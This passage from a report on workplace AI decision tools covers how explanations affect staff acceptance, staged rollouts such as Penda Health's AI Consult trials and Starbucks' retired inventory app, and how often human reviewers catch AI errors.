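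This makes it hard to say how much readability mattered. The two systems also used different data, and colleagues' involvement could have increased acceptance of a readable model too. The explanation for the result comes from 31 interviews with 14 employees, 10 of them decision-makers, at one company.

The simpler system may also have put allocators off because it looked too simple. *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022) found that people used advice much less when they thought the algorithm was too simple for the task. Thinking it was too complex made no significant difference. An allocator who has to consider holidays and promotions could reasonably doubt a formula that uses only the last three weeks' sales. If that was the problem at Tapestry, a readable model that accounted for holidays might have done better.

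The experiment is a good reason to doubt that showing staff the calculation will make them accept more advice, but not a good reason to hide it. Allocators benefited from accepting the opaque model's advice because the advice was good. If the model had started to make mistakes subtler than sending winter coats to Florida in July, allocators might have missed them, because they had little to check the advice against.

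### When the odd output is wrong

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home with antibiotics. The researchers trained several kinds of model on the same records. The most accurate were neural networks, whose reasoning people could not easily inspect.

One of the less accurate models produced rules that anyone could read. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the project, recalls the model learning that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. This looked absurd, so the researchers asked the doctors about it. The doctors thought it was probably a real pattern in the data, even though they regarded asthma as a serious risk factor.

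The doctors' decisions had created the pattern. Caruana (2017) explains that hospitals considered pneumonia patients with asthma to be at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek care sooner. Fewer of them died because of the aggressive treatment.

The danger came from using the prediction to decide who gets treatment. Suppose 15% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if treated at home, but only 5% die with intensive care. Most of these patients in the records received intensive care, so a model learns a risk of about 5% and classifies them as safe to send home. That estimate is accurate for the old treatment, but sending these patients home would triple the number of deaths.

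Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because asthma patients in those records also received the better treatment. To catch it, someone had to see the rule and know how hospitals treat asthma. The researchers could have corrected this pattern in the neural network's predictions, but the network might have learned others like it that nobody had noticed. For example, doctors may treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, so a model could wrongly learn that pregnancy makes pneumonia less dangerous.

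The project therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler statistical method that gives each patient characteristic a weight, although it was somewhat less accurate on past records. Its weight for asthma also lowered the predicted risk, but the researchers could see that weight and change it.

This is the strongest case for readable models in health decisions, but it doesn't show that explanations help frontline staff catch errors during a shift. Researchers found the rule while building the system and had time to discuss it with doctors. The rule also contradicted basic medical knowledge. An allocator at Tapestry who looked at a moving average had a much harder task, because nothing in the calculation was obviously wrong.

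A hospital can use both approaches. Developers and experienced clinicians can inspect the model's rules before launch, and the nurses who use it can see a shorter explanation suited to the decision they are making. The shorter explanation should still mention anything that strongly affects the result. For example, a doctor who is told only that a patient is low-risk may send her home, but would have a good chance of spotting the mistake if also told that asthma lowered her risk score.

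### Why a plausible reason can mislead

Experiments suggest that people often compare an explanation with what they already believe instead of judging how good it is. A good explanation may therefore fail to persuade staff, and a bad one may not make them more cautious.

*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) reports a field experiment on explanations that list the features behind a prediction. Such an explanation might attribute a high sales forecast to a coming holiday and strong sales last week. The list describes how the model uses its data, but people tend to read it as an account of causes and fill in the gaps from their own beliefs. The explanations led to confirmation bias, where people give more weight to evidence that supports what they already think. They also changed decision-makers' confidence in some predictions more than in others.

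A list of reasons is therefore unlikely to persuade workers to accept counterintuitive advice. When the reasons match a worker's beliefs, the worker becomes more confident but would probably have accepted the advice anyway. When they don't match, the list draws attention to the conflict. Noticing the conflict would have helped with the asthma rule, but it would have hurt at Zara, where the managers' beliefs were the problem.

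*On Interpretability and Overreliance* found that readable models could lead people to rely on them too much, the opposite of the error at Tapestry. Some readable models had this effect more than others. The study compared decisions made with a readable model and with an opaque one. It also measured participants' prior beliefs to estimate how much they should have relied on the model given the information they had.

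The two findings are compatible if people judge reasons by how plausible they sound. People can then believe wrong advice because the reason given is familiar, or doubt right advice because the reason is unfamiliar. To tell which error is more likely, an employer would need to know what its staff believe and how often those beliefs are correct, not just that the model is readable.

More detail doesn't necessarily help either. In one experiment, showing people how a model worked did not make them follow it more when doing so would have helped. It also made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The experiments that Green cites against relying on explanations suggest the same thing.

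Showing people how a model's predictions turned out may build trust more reliably than explaining the model. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* compared the two approaches and found that explanations did not consistently increase trust, while feedback on outcomes had a larger and more reliable effect. Zara's reference point also worked by showing managers results. But more trust is useful only if the system is trustworthy, and some employers cannot give quick feedback. For example, a doctor may never learn what happened to a patient who was sent home.

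Language models can now write these explanations in ordinary prose and answer follow-up questions. A store manager could ask whether a forecast includes Saturday's street festival instead of trying to work it out from a chart. That might make private information much easier to use. But a fluent answer can also make bad advice sound reasonable, and it may not describe how the system reached its recommendation. If a retailer adds a language model to an existing forecasting tool, the model needs access to the tool's inputs and calculations. Otherwise, it may give a plausible explanation that has no basis in them.

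We can't tell from the older experiments whether conversation will solve the problem. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues is a reason for caution, because no change in presentation made participants as accurate as the AI.

### What to tell staff

A good explanation helps workers find out why they disagree with the system. For the jumpers in the earlier example, it could read:

> We recommend keeping the price at €25 to earn as much as possible from this stock by the end of the sale, even if some is left over. We expect €2,000 at this price, compared with €1,800 if you cut it to €18 and sell everything. Jumpers have earned 42% of their full-price value so far, compared with 38% at this point last year. The forecast uses stock and recent sales, but not the weather or local events. Cutting the price makes sense if you think the jumpers would sell out at more than €20.

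The explanation starts with the goal because a manager who wants to clear the stock will keep disagreeing with the recommendations of a tool that maximises revenue, however good its forecast is. Stating the goal will not always increase adherence. Ride-hailing drivers who learn that their platform designs its advice to help the whole system might have more reason to ignore it. The platform should tell them anyway, since hiding the conflict would not remove it.

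The comparison with last year helps the manager judge the revenue figure. This part has the most direct field evidence, because Zara's managers saw the measure first without a comparison and then with one. The best comparison depends on the job. A farm adviser might find last season's yield on the same field more useful than a regional average, and a nurse might want to see how a patient's score has changed since yesterday.

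Listing the facts behind a recommendation lets staff spot what is missing. The car-parts merchants could improve forecasts for new products because they had spoken to manufacturers, and a list of inputs would have shown them that the system lacked this information. The list should be short and include important information the system lacks. At Tapestry, allocators went wrong when they tried to guess how the inputs produced the result. It may be safer to ask them to name a missing fact, such as a road closure outside the store, than to ask whether the result seems reasonable. People can still invent a story about a road closure, but a manager can check whether the road was closed.

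The last sentence of the example states what would change the advice. It turns a vague disagreement about whether €25 is too high into a specific question about whether the jumpers would sell out at more than €20. A manager who has sold similar jumpers for years may be able to answer that question. In a hospital, the equivalent could be a test result that would move a patient from low risk to high risk. The threshold has to come from the system's own calculation. If the system can't supply one, the employer should leave that sentence out of the explanation instead of letting a language model guess.

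Colleagues who have tested the tool can also help if they report where it failed. At Tapestry, knowing that peers had been involved made allocators more willing to accept the model's advice. An endorsement alone would probably make them more willing to accept its mistakes too. A report such as "Maria's team tested this for three months and found that it orders too little before school holidays" gives staff a reason to trust the tool most of the time and to doubt its orders before school holidays.

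Before launch, the employer can test an explanation on past cases with known outcomes. It should choose cases likely to surprise staff, including some where the system was wrong, and show half the staff the recommendation with the explanation and the other half the recommendation alone. If the explanation makes staff accept more of the right recommendations but also more of the wrong ones, the employer has to decide whether the gain is worth the extra errors. It may well be when the decision is about a jumper, but probably isn't when it is about a pneumonia patient.

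## Rolling out in stages, from low-stakes tasks upward

A tool that does well on past cases can still fail on new patients. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which had a blockage needing surgery. On images held back from the original records, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means it always ranks a blocked kidney above an unblocked one and 0.5 is no better than chance. On new patients at a Toronto children's hospital, it scored 0.50 and classified every kidney as blocked.

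The mistake could not affect any child's treatment because the hospital was running the model in shadow mode, so the clinicians never saw its output. Shadow mode is usually the first of four steps. The organisation next shows the advice to a few users, then to many, and may finally let the system carry out some decisions automatically.

### What each step can reveal

Shadow mode is good at exposing problems with data. Kwong and colleagues first suspected that the model had failed because the new patients were younger and had more blockages on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised its score only to 0.51. The main problem was the image format. The model had learned from JPEG files, but the new images were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to 0.85. A retrained version scored 0.91 in a second shadow-mode test, known in medicine as a silent trial.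 It still wrongly flagged 46% of the unblocked kidneys, partly because the team had set it to miss very few blockages.

Hospitals can also use this step to prepare for launch. One British evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, used shadow results to choose the software's settings and write its safety documentation. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends measuring how often data are missing, how quickly the system responds, and how often it is run on patients it isn't equipped to assess.

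Shadow mode hides the model's advice from staff, so it can't provide evidence about overrides, automation bias or alert fatigue. It also shows only what happened under the decisions staff actually made, so the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk would have passed this test.

Silent trials also vary a lot in quality. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a review which found that there are no formal guidelines for these trials and that some relied on measures with no clinical use. A hospital told that a tool has "passed a silent trial" should therefore ask what the trial measured.

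Showing the advice to a few users shows whether they understand it and whether it arrives in time to be useful. Five people can find most of the irritating faults in a screen within a week. But users in small trials are often volunteers, who may be keener and more patient than their colleagues, and they see too few cases to reveal much about rare errors. A small trial can also miss faults that appear only under heavy use.

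When many staff receive the advice, the organisation can measure whether their decisions improve by comparing them with the decisions of staff who don't have it yet. The easiest way to make the comparison fair is to choose at random who receives the advice first. A staged rollout leaves some staff waiting anyway, so random selection adds little extra work.

Even a large trial in which the system only advises staff doesn't show what would happen without human checks, because staff will have corrected some of its errors. To find out, the organisation has to let the system act alone on a narrow class of decisions. A supermarket could let it order tinned food without review, as long as each order stays within 10% of the previous week's, and leave fresh meat orders to staff. Someone still has to check a random sample of the automatic orders, or the supermarket will learn only of the mistakes that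 customers or staff happen to notice. The 10% limit also keeps the system's worst suggestions out of the results, so good results are weak evidence for removing the limit.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a system makes a dangerous error in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

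(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

After 300 cases without an error, the upper bound is about 1%. Getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000. If reviewers do find errors, they need more cases to support the same claim:

| Errors found | Cases needed for an upper bound of 1% | Cases needed for an upper bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
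| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

An organisation should decide how many cases to test and how many errors to allow before it starts. If it allows no errors in 300 cases, a good tool with a true error rate of 0.1% would fail 26% of the time. If it plans for 475 cases and allows one error, the same tool would fail only about 8% of the time.

Repeating a failed test makes it more likely that a tool will pass by chance. A tool with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error. If its developers make only a cosmetic change after each failure and try again, it has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. The organisation should therefore count earlier failures as evidence against the tool unless the developers can show that they fixed the cause.

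The calculation also holds only if reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half, the upper bound on the error rate after 300 apparently clean cases is 2%. The chain also learns much less from 300 orders from one shop on one Saturday than from 300 spread across shops and seasons, because whatever made one of that Saturday's orders easy probably made the rest easy too.

Whether a 0.1% error rate is good enough depends on the task. It means one bad order a day for a retailer placing 1,000 orders a day, but it could put one patient a day in danger at clinics seeing 1,000 patients a day.

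Cases can take a long time to collect. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent test at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that covered 1,052 admissions in six months. At that pace, 3,000 admissions would take about 17 months. At Recidiviz, the nonprofit that builds software for probation officers, people read only about 20 meetings a week in the third phase, so 3,000 would take almost three years.

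### Three versions in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, offers the most complete account of a staged rollout in health care. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda used three kinds of decision support, one after another.

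In 2019 and 2020, Penda added rule-based prompts to its electronic records to remind staff of the guidelines for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%, though other quality improvements made during that time also helped. The rules covered only a small part of what clinicians dealt with each day.

In February 2024, Penda introduced an assistant based on a large language model. Clinicians had to click a button to ask for its feedback. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and found no unsafe output in the 99 it could assess. With a sample that small, the true rate of unsafe output could still have been as high as about 3%. At that rate, the assistant would have produced about 12,000 unsafe outputs a year if it had commented on all of Penda's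 roughly 400,000 annual visits. The audit was enough to justify a larger trial in which clinicians kept control, which Penda then ran.

The new version, AI Consult, checked the record in the background whenever a clinician finished one part and moved to the next. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell offered advice that the clinician could open or ignore. A red alert interrupted the clinician, who had to acknowledge it but could leave the decision unchanged.

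Much of this design came from testing. Penda had considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. An early version had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

On 30 January 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, so Penda could count the alerts they would have received. The main measure of use was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the final signal for at least one kind of decision was still red. Fixing the problem usually cleared the signal, so a high rate meant that clinicians had not seen the alerts, had not read them or had chosen not to act.

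At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, and after a month the clinicians who could see the alerts were doing only slightly better. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found that most were sound. Its staff watched clinicians at work and found that the system had slowed as the number of simultaneous requests rose. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians were also writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so the alerts came too late. Penda coached them to write during the visit.

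It also appointed peer champions in each clinic, who gave weekly feedback and shared how they used the tool. Clinical leaders discussed real cases where a red alert had improved care. Each clinician received their own left-in-red rate and their ranking among colleagues, which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. The clinicians who had ignored the most alerts improved least, and their rates worsened again towards the end.

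The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The table shows how many fewer errors they found among clinicians with AI Consult than in the comparison group:

| Type of error | First month | Main period, March to mid-April |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
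| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The first-month figures for diagnosis and treatment could be due to chance. Korom and colleagues credit much of the later improvement to coaching, feedback and recognition. That seems plausible, but Penda also made the system faster and refined its alerts, and clinicians had more time to get used to it, so the study can't separate these effects.

Penda was ranking staff on a form of adherence, which can rise without decisions getting better. The physicians' ratings suggest decisions did improve, but they were based on written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore be better note-keeping. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. About a week after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison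 group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. A further randomised trial at Penda followed in 2026.

OpenAI funded the 2025 study, supplied the model, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Several authors also worked there. Random allocation and blind ratings limit how much this could have influenced the result, but OpenAI had a commercial interest in the outcome, so an independent replication would be very useful.

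The median visit also took longer with AI Consult, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Penda avoided one treatment error for about every 14 visits, or roughly every 48 minutes of extra clinician time, although clinicians also avoided other kinds of error in that time.

In each group, one patient died after the system had raised red alerts. The patient in the comparison group was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, and the clinician could not see the alerts because the system was in shadow mode. The patient in the AI group was an infant with low oxygen, and the alerts recommended giving oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because early in the first month alerts did not always appear on the screen. Penda's reviewers judged that acting on the alerts might have prevented both deaths. They found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

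*Transforming sepsis management* warns that silent tests complicate informed consent, because the system may produce information that could help a patient but that the clinician cannot see. Withholding alerts is easier to defend while nobody knows whether they help. A hospital could reduce the danger by asking a doctor outside the trial to watch for the most urgent silent alerts and phone the clinic. This would slightly weaken the comparison, but the added safety seems worth it.

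### Easy cases and hard ones

Starting with easy, low-stakes tasks limits the damage from mistakes while an organisation is still learning. It is much less clear that success on those tasks predicts success on harder ones.

Suppose a tool handles 3,000 cases without an error, and 30 of them were hard. The upper bound on its overall error rate is 0.1%, but the bound for hard cases is about 9.5%, because it is based on only 30 cases. If hard cases are also the ones where mistakes kill people, the overall figure is close to useless. An organisation can collect more hard cases from past records and test the tool on them separately, though the records will identify only the hard cases that somebody recognised.

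An AI tool can perform better on one task than on another, even within the same visit. At Penda, physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the final signal on diagnosis was red and 21% where it was green, so the signal was informative. For the choice of tests, they found errors in 29% of visits with a red signal and 31% with a green one. The 29% figure is imprecise because there were few red signals about tests, but the yellow signals did no better. Judging AI Consult by its diagnoses would have led people to expect too much of its advice on tests.

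A staged rollout can also teach staff to trust the tool too much. After months of correct advice on simple cases, they may stop checking carefully, then carry that habit into work where the tool is less reliable. Its record on simple cases doesn't show how well it will do there.

There is little evidence on whether trust carries over from one tool to the next. Penda's clinicians had used the rule-based prompts for years and the assistant for almost a year, yet in the first month they left nearly as many red alerts unresolved as colleagues who could not see the alerts. Slow responses may explain much of that, so it is not a clean test of trust. It does suggest that an organisation should budget for training and coaching at every step rather than rely on goodwill from the last tool.

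### Counting milk at Starbucks

Counting stock is among the lowest-stakes operational tasks. In September 2025, Starbucks rolled out a tool called Automated Counting across its North American stores. Baristas pointed a tablet at the shelves, and software made by a small company called NomadGo counted syrups, milks and other drink ingredients. According to GeekWire's *Starbucks scrapped an AI inventory tool and left a Seattle area startup*, the aim was to cut an hour-long chore to 10 to 12 minutes. The tool did not recommend actions, but its counts affected what each store received.

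For *Inside Starbucks' supply struggles*, the Reuters reporter Cunningham spoke to ten café workers and managers who said the app often confused similar kinds of milk or missed items. Starbucks' promotional video showed the app failing to recognise a bottle of peppermint syrup. NomadGo's website described the app as 99% accurate. Starbucks said it had improved product availability but did not say by how much.

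Starbucks retired the tool in May 2026 and went back to counting by hand. The company told Cunningham that it wanted to "standardize how inventory is counted across coffeehouses". In a statement reported by the trade publication Supply Chain Dive, it said it was being disciplined about where automation adds value. Starbucks did not concede in either statement that the tool was inaccurate.

In *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026), Carl Addison, a shift supervisor in Washington state, said stores had to spend a lot of time rearranging their storage for the app. Miscounts then led to wrong deliveries. Addison said the app "started off not particularly accurate and got less accurate over time". The company shared a message from another employee, who liked the idea but found that "the execution was proving difficult".

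Both accounts can be true. A company that wants to count all its stock the same way must either extend the tool to the rest or drop it, and complaints about accuracy would make that choice easier.

A wrong milk count does little harm, but finding it can take a lot of work. Suppose a store has 200 kinds of item and the tool counts 99% of them correctly. Two counts are wrong, but nobody knows which. If a barista checks everything by hand, the store spends 12 minutes on the scan and 60 on the count, 12 minutes more than it spent without the tool. The tool saves time only if baristas can leave more than a fifth of the stock unchecked, so they need a way to tell which items they can skip.

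The tool may have added work even when it ran as intended. At launch, Starbucks said stores using it were counting stock eight times as often, according to Restaurant Dive. Eight scans of 10 to 12 minutes take 80 to 96 minutes, compared with about 60 for the single hand count they replaced. More up-to-date counts may be worth the extra time, but only if they are accurate. Across 11,300 stores, even five extra minutes per store each day adds up to more than 900 hours of work a day.

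Starbucks had tested the tool for years before the launch, but then expanded it quickly to every store. With a slower expansion, Starbucks could have compared total counting time and stock shortages in a few hundred stores using the tool with those in similar stores that still counted by hand. That would have shown whether the tool was worth having before baristas across the continent rearranged their shelves.

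### When to advance, stop or go back

An organisation should write down its criteria before it sees the results, because a team that has spent a year on a tool will find reasons to continue. For software that advises doctors on prescriptions, a hospital might use these:

| Step | Move on if | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | No dangerous advice in 3,000 cases, with at least 300 hard cases tested separately | Data are often missing, or the tool does badly for one group of patients |
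| A few doctors | They understand the advice and get it before they decide | Checking the advice takes more time than it is worth |
| Half the doctors, chosen at random | They make fewer serious errors than the other half | There is no improvement by a fixed date, or the tool causes serious harm |
| Automatic renewal of a few low-risk drugs | Random checks find no more errors than when doctors review every case | Errors stay above the limit, or the underlying model changes and nobody has retested it |

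Having a separate standard for each step matters more than the exact numbers. A tool can be accurate in shadow mode and still fail with its first users because its advice comes too late.

Recidiviz treats its limits as binding, and Inagaki writes that moving to the next phase "isn't a judgment call". After full release, people still review every output that the automated evaluator flags, plus a sample of those it rates as good. That sample matters most because it is the only way to find the kinds of mistake the evaluator can't detect. Recidiviz also runs the same test on the old and new versions whenever a change affects the output.

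Going back to an old method is harder than it looks. DiMe's *Implementing AI in Healthcare*, a guide for hospitals, recommends setting up a rollback procedure before launch, along with the thresholds that would trigger it. Employees at Starbucks said that an earlier system, which recommended how much each store should order, tended to order too little. Cunningham reports that the company scaled it back shortly before its autumn promotion in 2025, and that stores across the United States then received far more seasonal food than they could sell. The timing does not prove that the change caused the surplus, but a busy promotion is a poor time to hand ordering back to people who have been relying on software. Staff should keep practising the old method until the organisation is sure it will not need it.

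Hospitals have few published examples to follow. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that many papers call for clear ownership and rules for retiring models, but few show how organisations put these into practice.

A company can end a rollout and return to the technology later. McDonald's dropped an AI system that took drive-through orders, and two years later it was testing a new one at five restaurants, according to Restaurant Technology News' *Why Starbucks Was Right to Pull the Plug on Its AI Inventory* (2026).

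### The cost of going slowly

Staging can deprive people of a tool that works. Korom and colleagues estimate that full use of AI Consult would avert diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year. At that rate, withholding it from half the clinicians during the seven-week main period left roughly 1,500 patients with a diagnostic error they might have avoided. Zara took until 2012 to extend a pricing tool that had already raised revenue in its 2008 pilot. Staff may also use other tools while they wait. Inagaki writes that many probation officers already use general-purpose AI tools for their notes, so a long trial of a safer tool can leave them using a riskier one.

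Another worry is that trials never end. The Next Web's *Starbucks pulls its AI inventory tool nine months in* cites a finding by MIT's NANDA initiative that only 5% of companies' generative AI pilots reached production, and that 95% had no measurable effect on profit. Those figures do not show that caution held the projects back, since stopping a pilot with no measurable benefit is the right decision. Pilots are wasteful when they continue because nobody has said what result would end them. Setting a fixed date to decide whether to continue solves that problem better than skipping the pilot.

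DiMe suggests launching everywhere at once when a tool is simple to integrate, the need is urgent and the organisation is well prepared. In a staged rollout, the decision to move to the next stage should depend more on how many cases the tool has been used on than on how much time has passed. A retailer that makes thousands of easily reversed decisions a day might finish a stage in a fortnight, while a hospital ward needs a year.

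At Penda, a faster launch would probably have gained very little at first, because the alerts barely changed decisions in the opening month and responses were slow. Launching for everyone in January would have exposed about twice as many clinicians to these problems, and some of them might have got into the habit of ignoring the alerts.

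## How well human checks catch errors

Penda's clinicians made the final decisions about every patient and could leave even a red alert unresolved. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a second trial, shows how they used that freedom. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

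Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The counts in the paper's flow diagram show how they treated good and bad alerts:

| Physicians' rating of the alert | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 918 | 180 | 532 | 206 |
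| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | 9 | 16 | 17 |

Clinicians rejected 40% of the unsafe alerts and 22% of the safe ones, so they had some ability to tell safe alerts from unsafe ones. But they followed about a fifth of each kind in full, and they rejected 12 safe alerts for every unsafe one. With only 42 unsafe alerts, the true rejection rate for unsafe alerts could be anywhere from about 27% to 56%. The 16 unsafe alerts that clinicians partly followed are hard to classify, because a clinician may have used the sensible part of an alert and ignored the dangerous part. Reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events to the tool.

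The physicians judged 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified, but 487 of these 716 responses were cases of partial adherence. In most of those, the physicians presumably thought the clinician should have done more of what the alert recommended. They were harsher on outright rejections, and considered only 18 of 232 justified. Their standard may have been too strict, because they worked from records that might not mention, say, that a patient couldn't pay for a test. They also knew what the AI had recommended, which could have influenced them.

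The sample covers only red alerts, so it can't show how often clinicians noticed when the system wrongly gave a green tick. Those errors may be harder to catch because nothing on the screen prompts a second look.

The trial used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. A better model would probably give fewer unsafe alerts, but clinicians would not necessarily catch a larger share of the rest.

### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

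Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or being harmed by a missed diagnosis. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI, but after adjustment the odds of failure were lower with it (odds ratio 0.77).

The likely reason is that the two groups attended a different mix of clinics, because Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians rather than patients. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the AI and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, the AI group will have more failures even if the AI helps.

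A hypothetical example with two clinics shows how this works:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 fail (3.0%) | 16 of 400 fail (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 fail (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 fail (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 fail (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 fail (1.9%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attended the clinic with sicker people. The real trial adjusts for this by comparing patients within clinics, and it also allows for differences between clinicians.

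The adjusted result still doesn't establish a benefit. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the odds of failure with the AI could be anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. One of them, Bilal Mateen, estimates in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

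Clinicians with the AI wrote better notes, and the physicians were more likely to rate their diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate. Any benefit to patients may have been small partly because clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the good red alerts. The trial didn't compare levels of adherence, so it cannot show how patients would have fared if clinicians had followed more of these alerts.

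### What happens when the advice is wrong

Because real tools may make few serious mistakes, researchers often add errors deliberately. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases.

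Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors in three of six cases. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points across all six cases. If the groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

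The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals were much more accurate with correct advice, but less accurate with incorrect advice, than they were without help.

Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

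| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is effectively a catch rate, and even the best group caught fewer than half of the errors. A hospital shouldn't expect exactly these figures from its own staff, because the AI was simulated and was wrong in 30% of the later cases. Readers might be less watchful with a tool that was wrong much less often.

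### Why people miss errors

Rare errors make checking unrewarding. Suppose a reviewer spends two minutes on each case and never misses a mistake. If the system is wrong once in ten cases, she finds an error every 20 minutes on average. If it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, she works for more than 33 hours to find one. Her manager will also struggle to tell whether she is checking carefully, since a careless reviewer would have the same clean record for most of the week. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 analysis in which Bastani and Cachon conclude that stronger AI can make it harder to give people an incentive to stay vigilant.

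Reviewers may also have little time. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that her team may see five or six patients an hour. That leaves 10 to 12 minutes to examine each patient, write the notes and deal with any alerts. In the trial, the median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without the AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, which is when a proper check would take longest.

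Seeing the advice first can change what the reviewer notices. A radiologist who has already read that a mammogram looks harmless may look less closely at a faint shadow, and she can no longer know what she would have concluded without the suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that language models could make this worse because they write fluently, but notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly.

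Finally, a reviewer can suspect an error and still let it through because rejecting the advice is risky for her. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this risk as an extra personal loss that people bear if they depart from a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. The loss could come from an audit, a reprimand or just the feeling of having made an avoidable mistake.

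Suppose a doctor must decide whether to test a patient or send her home. A needless test costs C = 1 and a missed illness costs M = 9. The doctor should test if the chance of illness is above

C / (C + M) = 1/10, or 10%

Now suppose the software recommends sending the patient home, and the doctor expects an extra personal cost D = 1 if she orders a test anyway and it finds nothing. She will test only if the chance of illness is above

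(C + D) / (C + D + M) = 2/11, or about 18%

If she has taken the software's advice into account and still puts the chance of illness at 15%, she sends the patient home even though she thinks the patient needs the test. More training in spotting errors wouldn't help, because she has already spotted this one.

The same fear can lead to needless tests when the software recommends testing. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the software sometimes give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, so that the doctor can use her own information without contradicting a recommendation. The doctor loses the software's information about the case, but in their model the final decisions can still improve. This result is theoretical, and how well the approach works in a hospital would depend on how much doctors there would personally stand to lose by contradicting the software.

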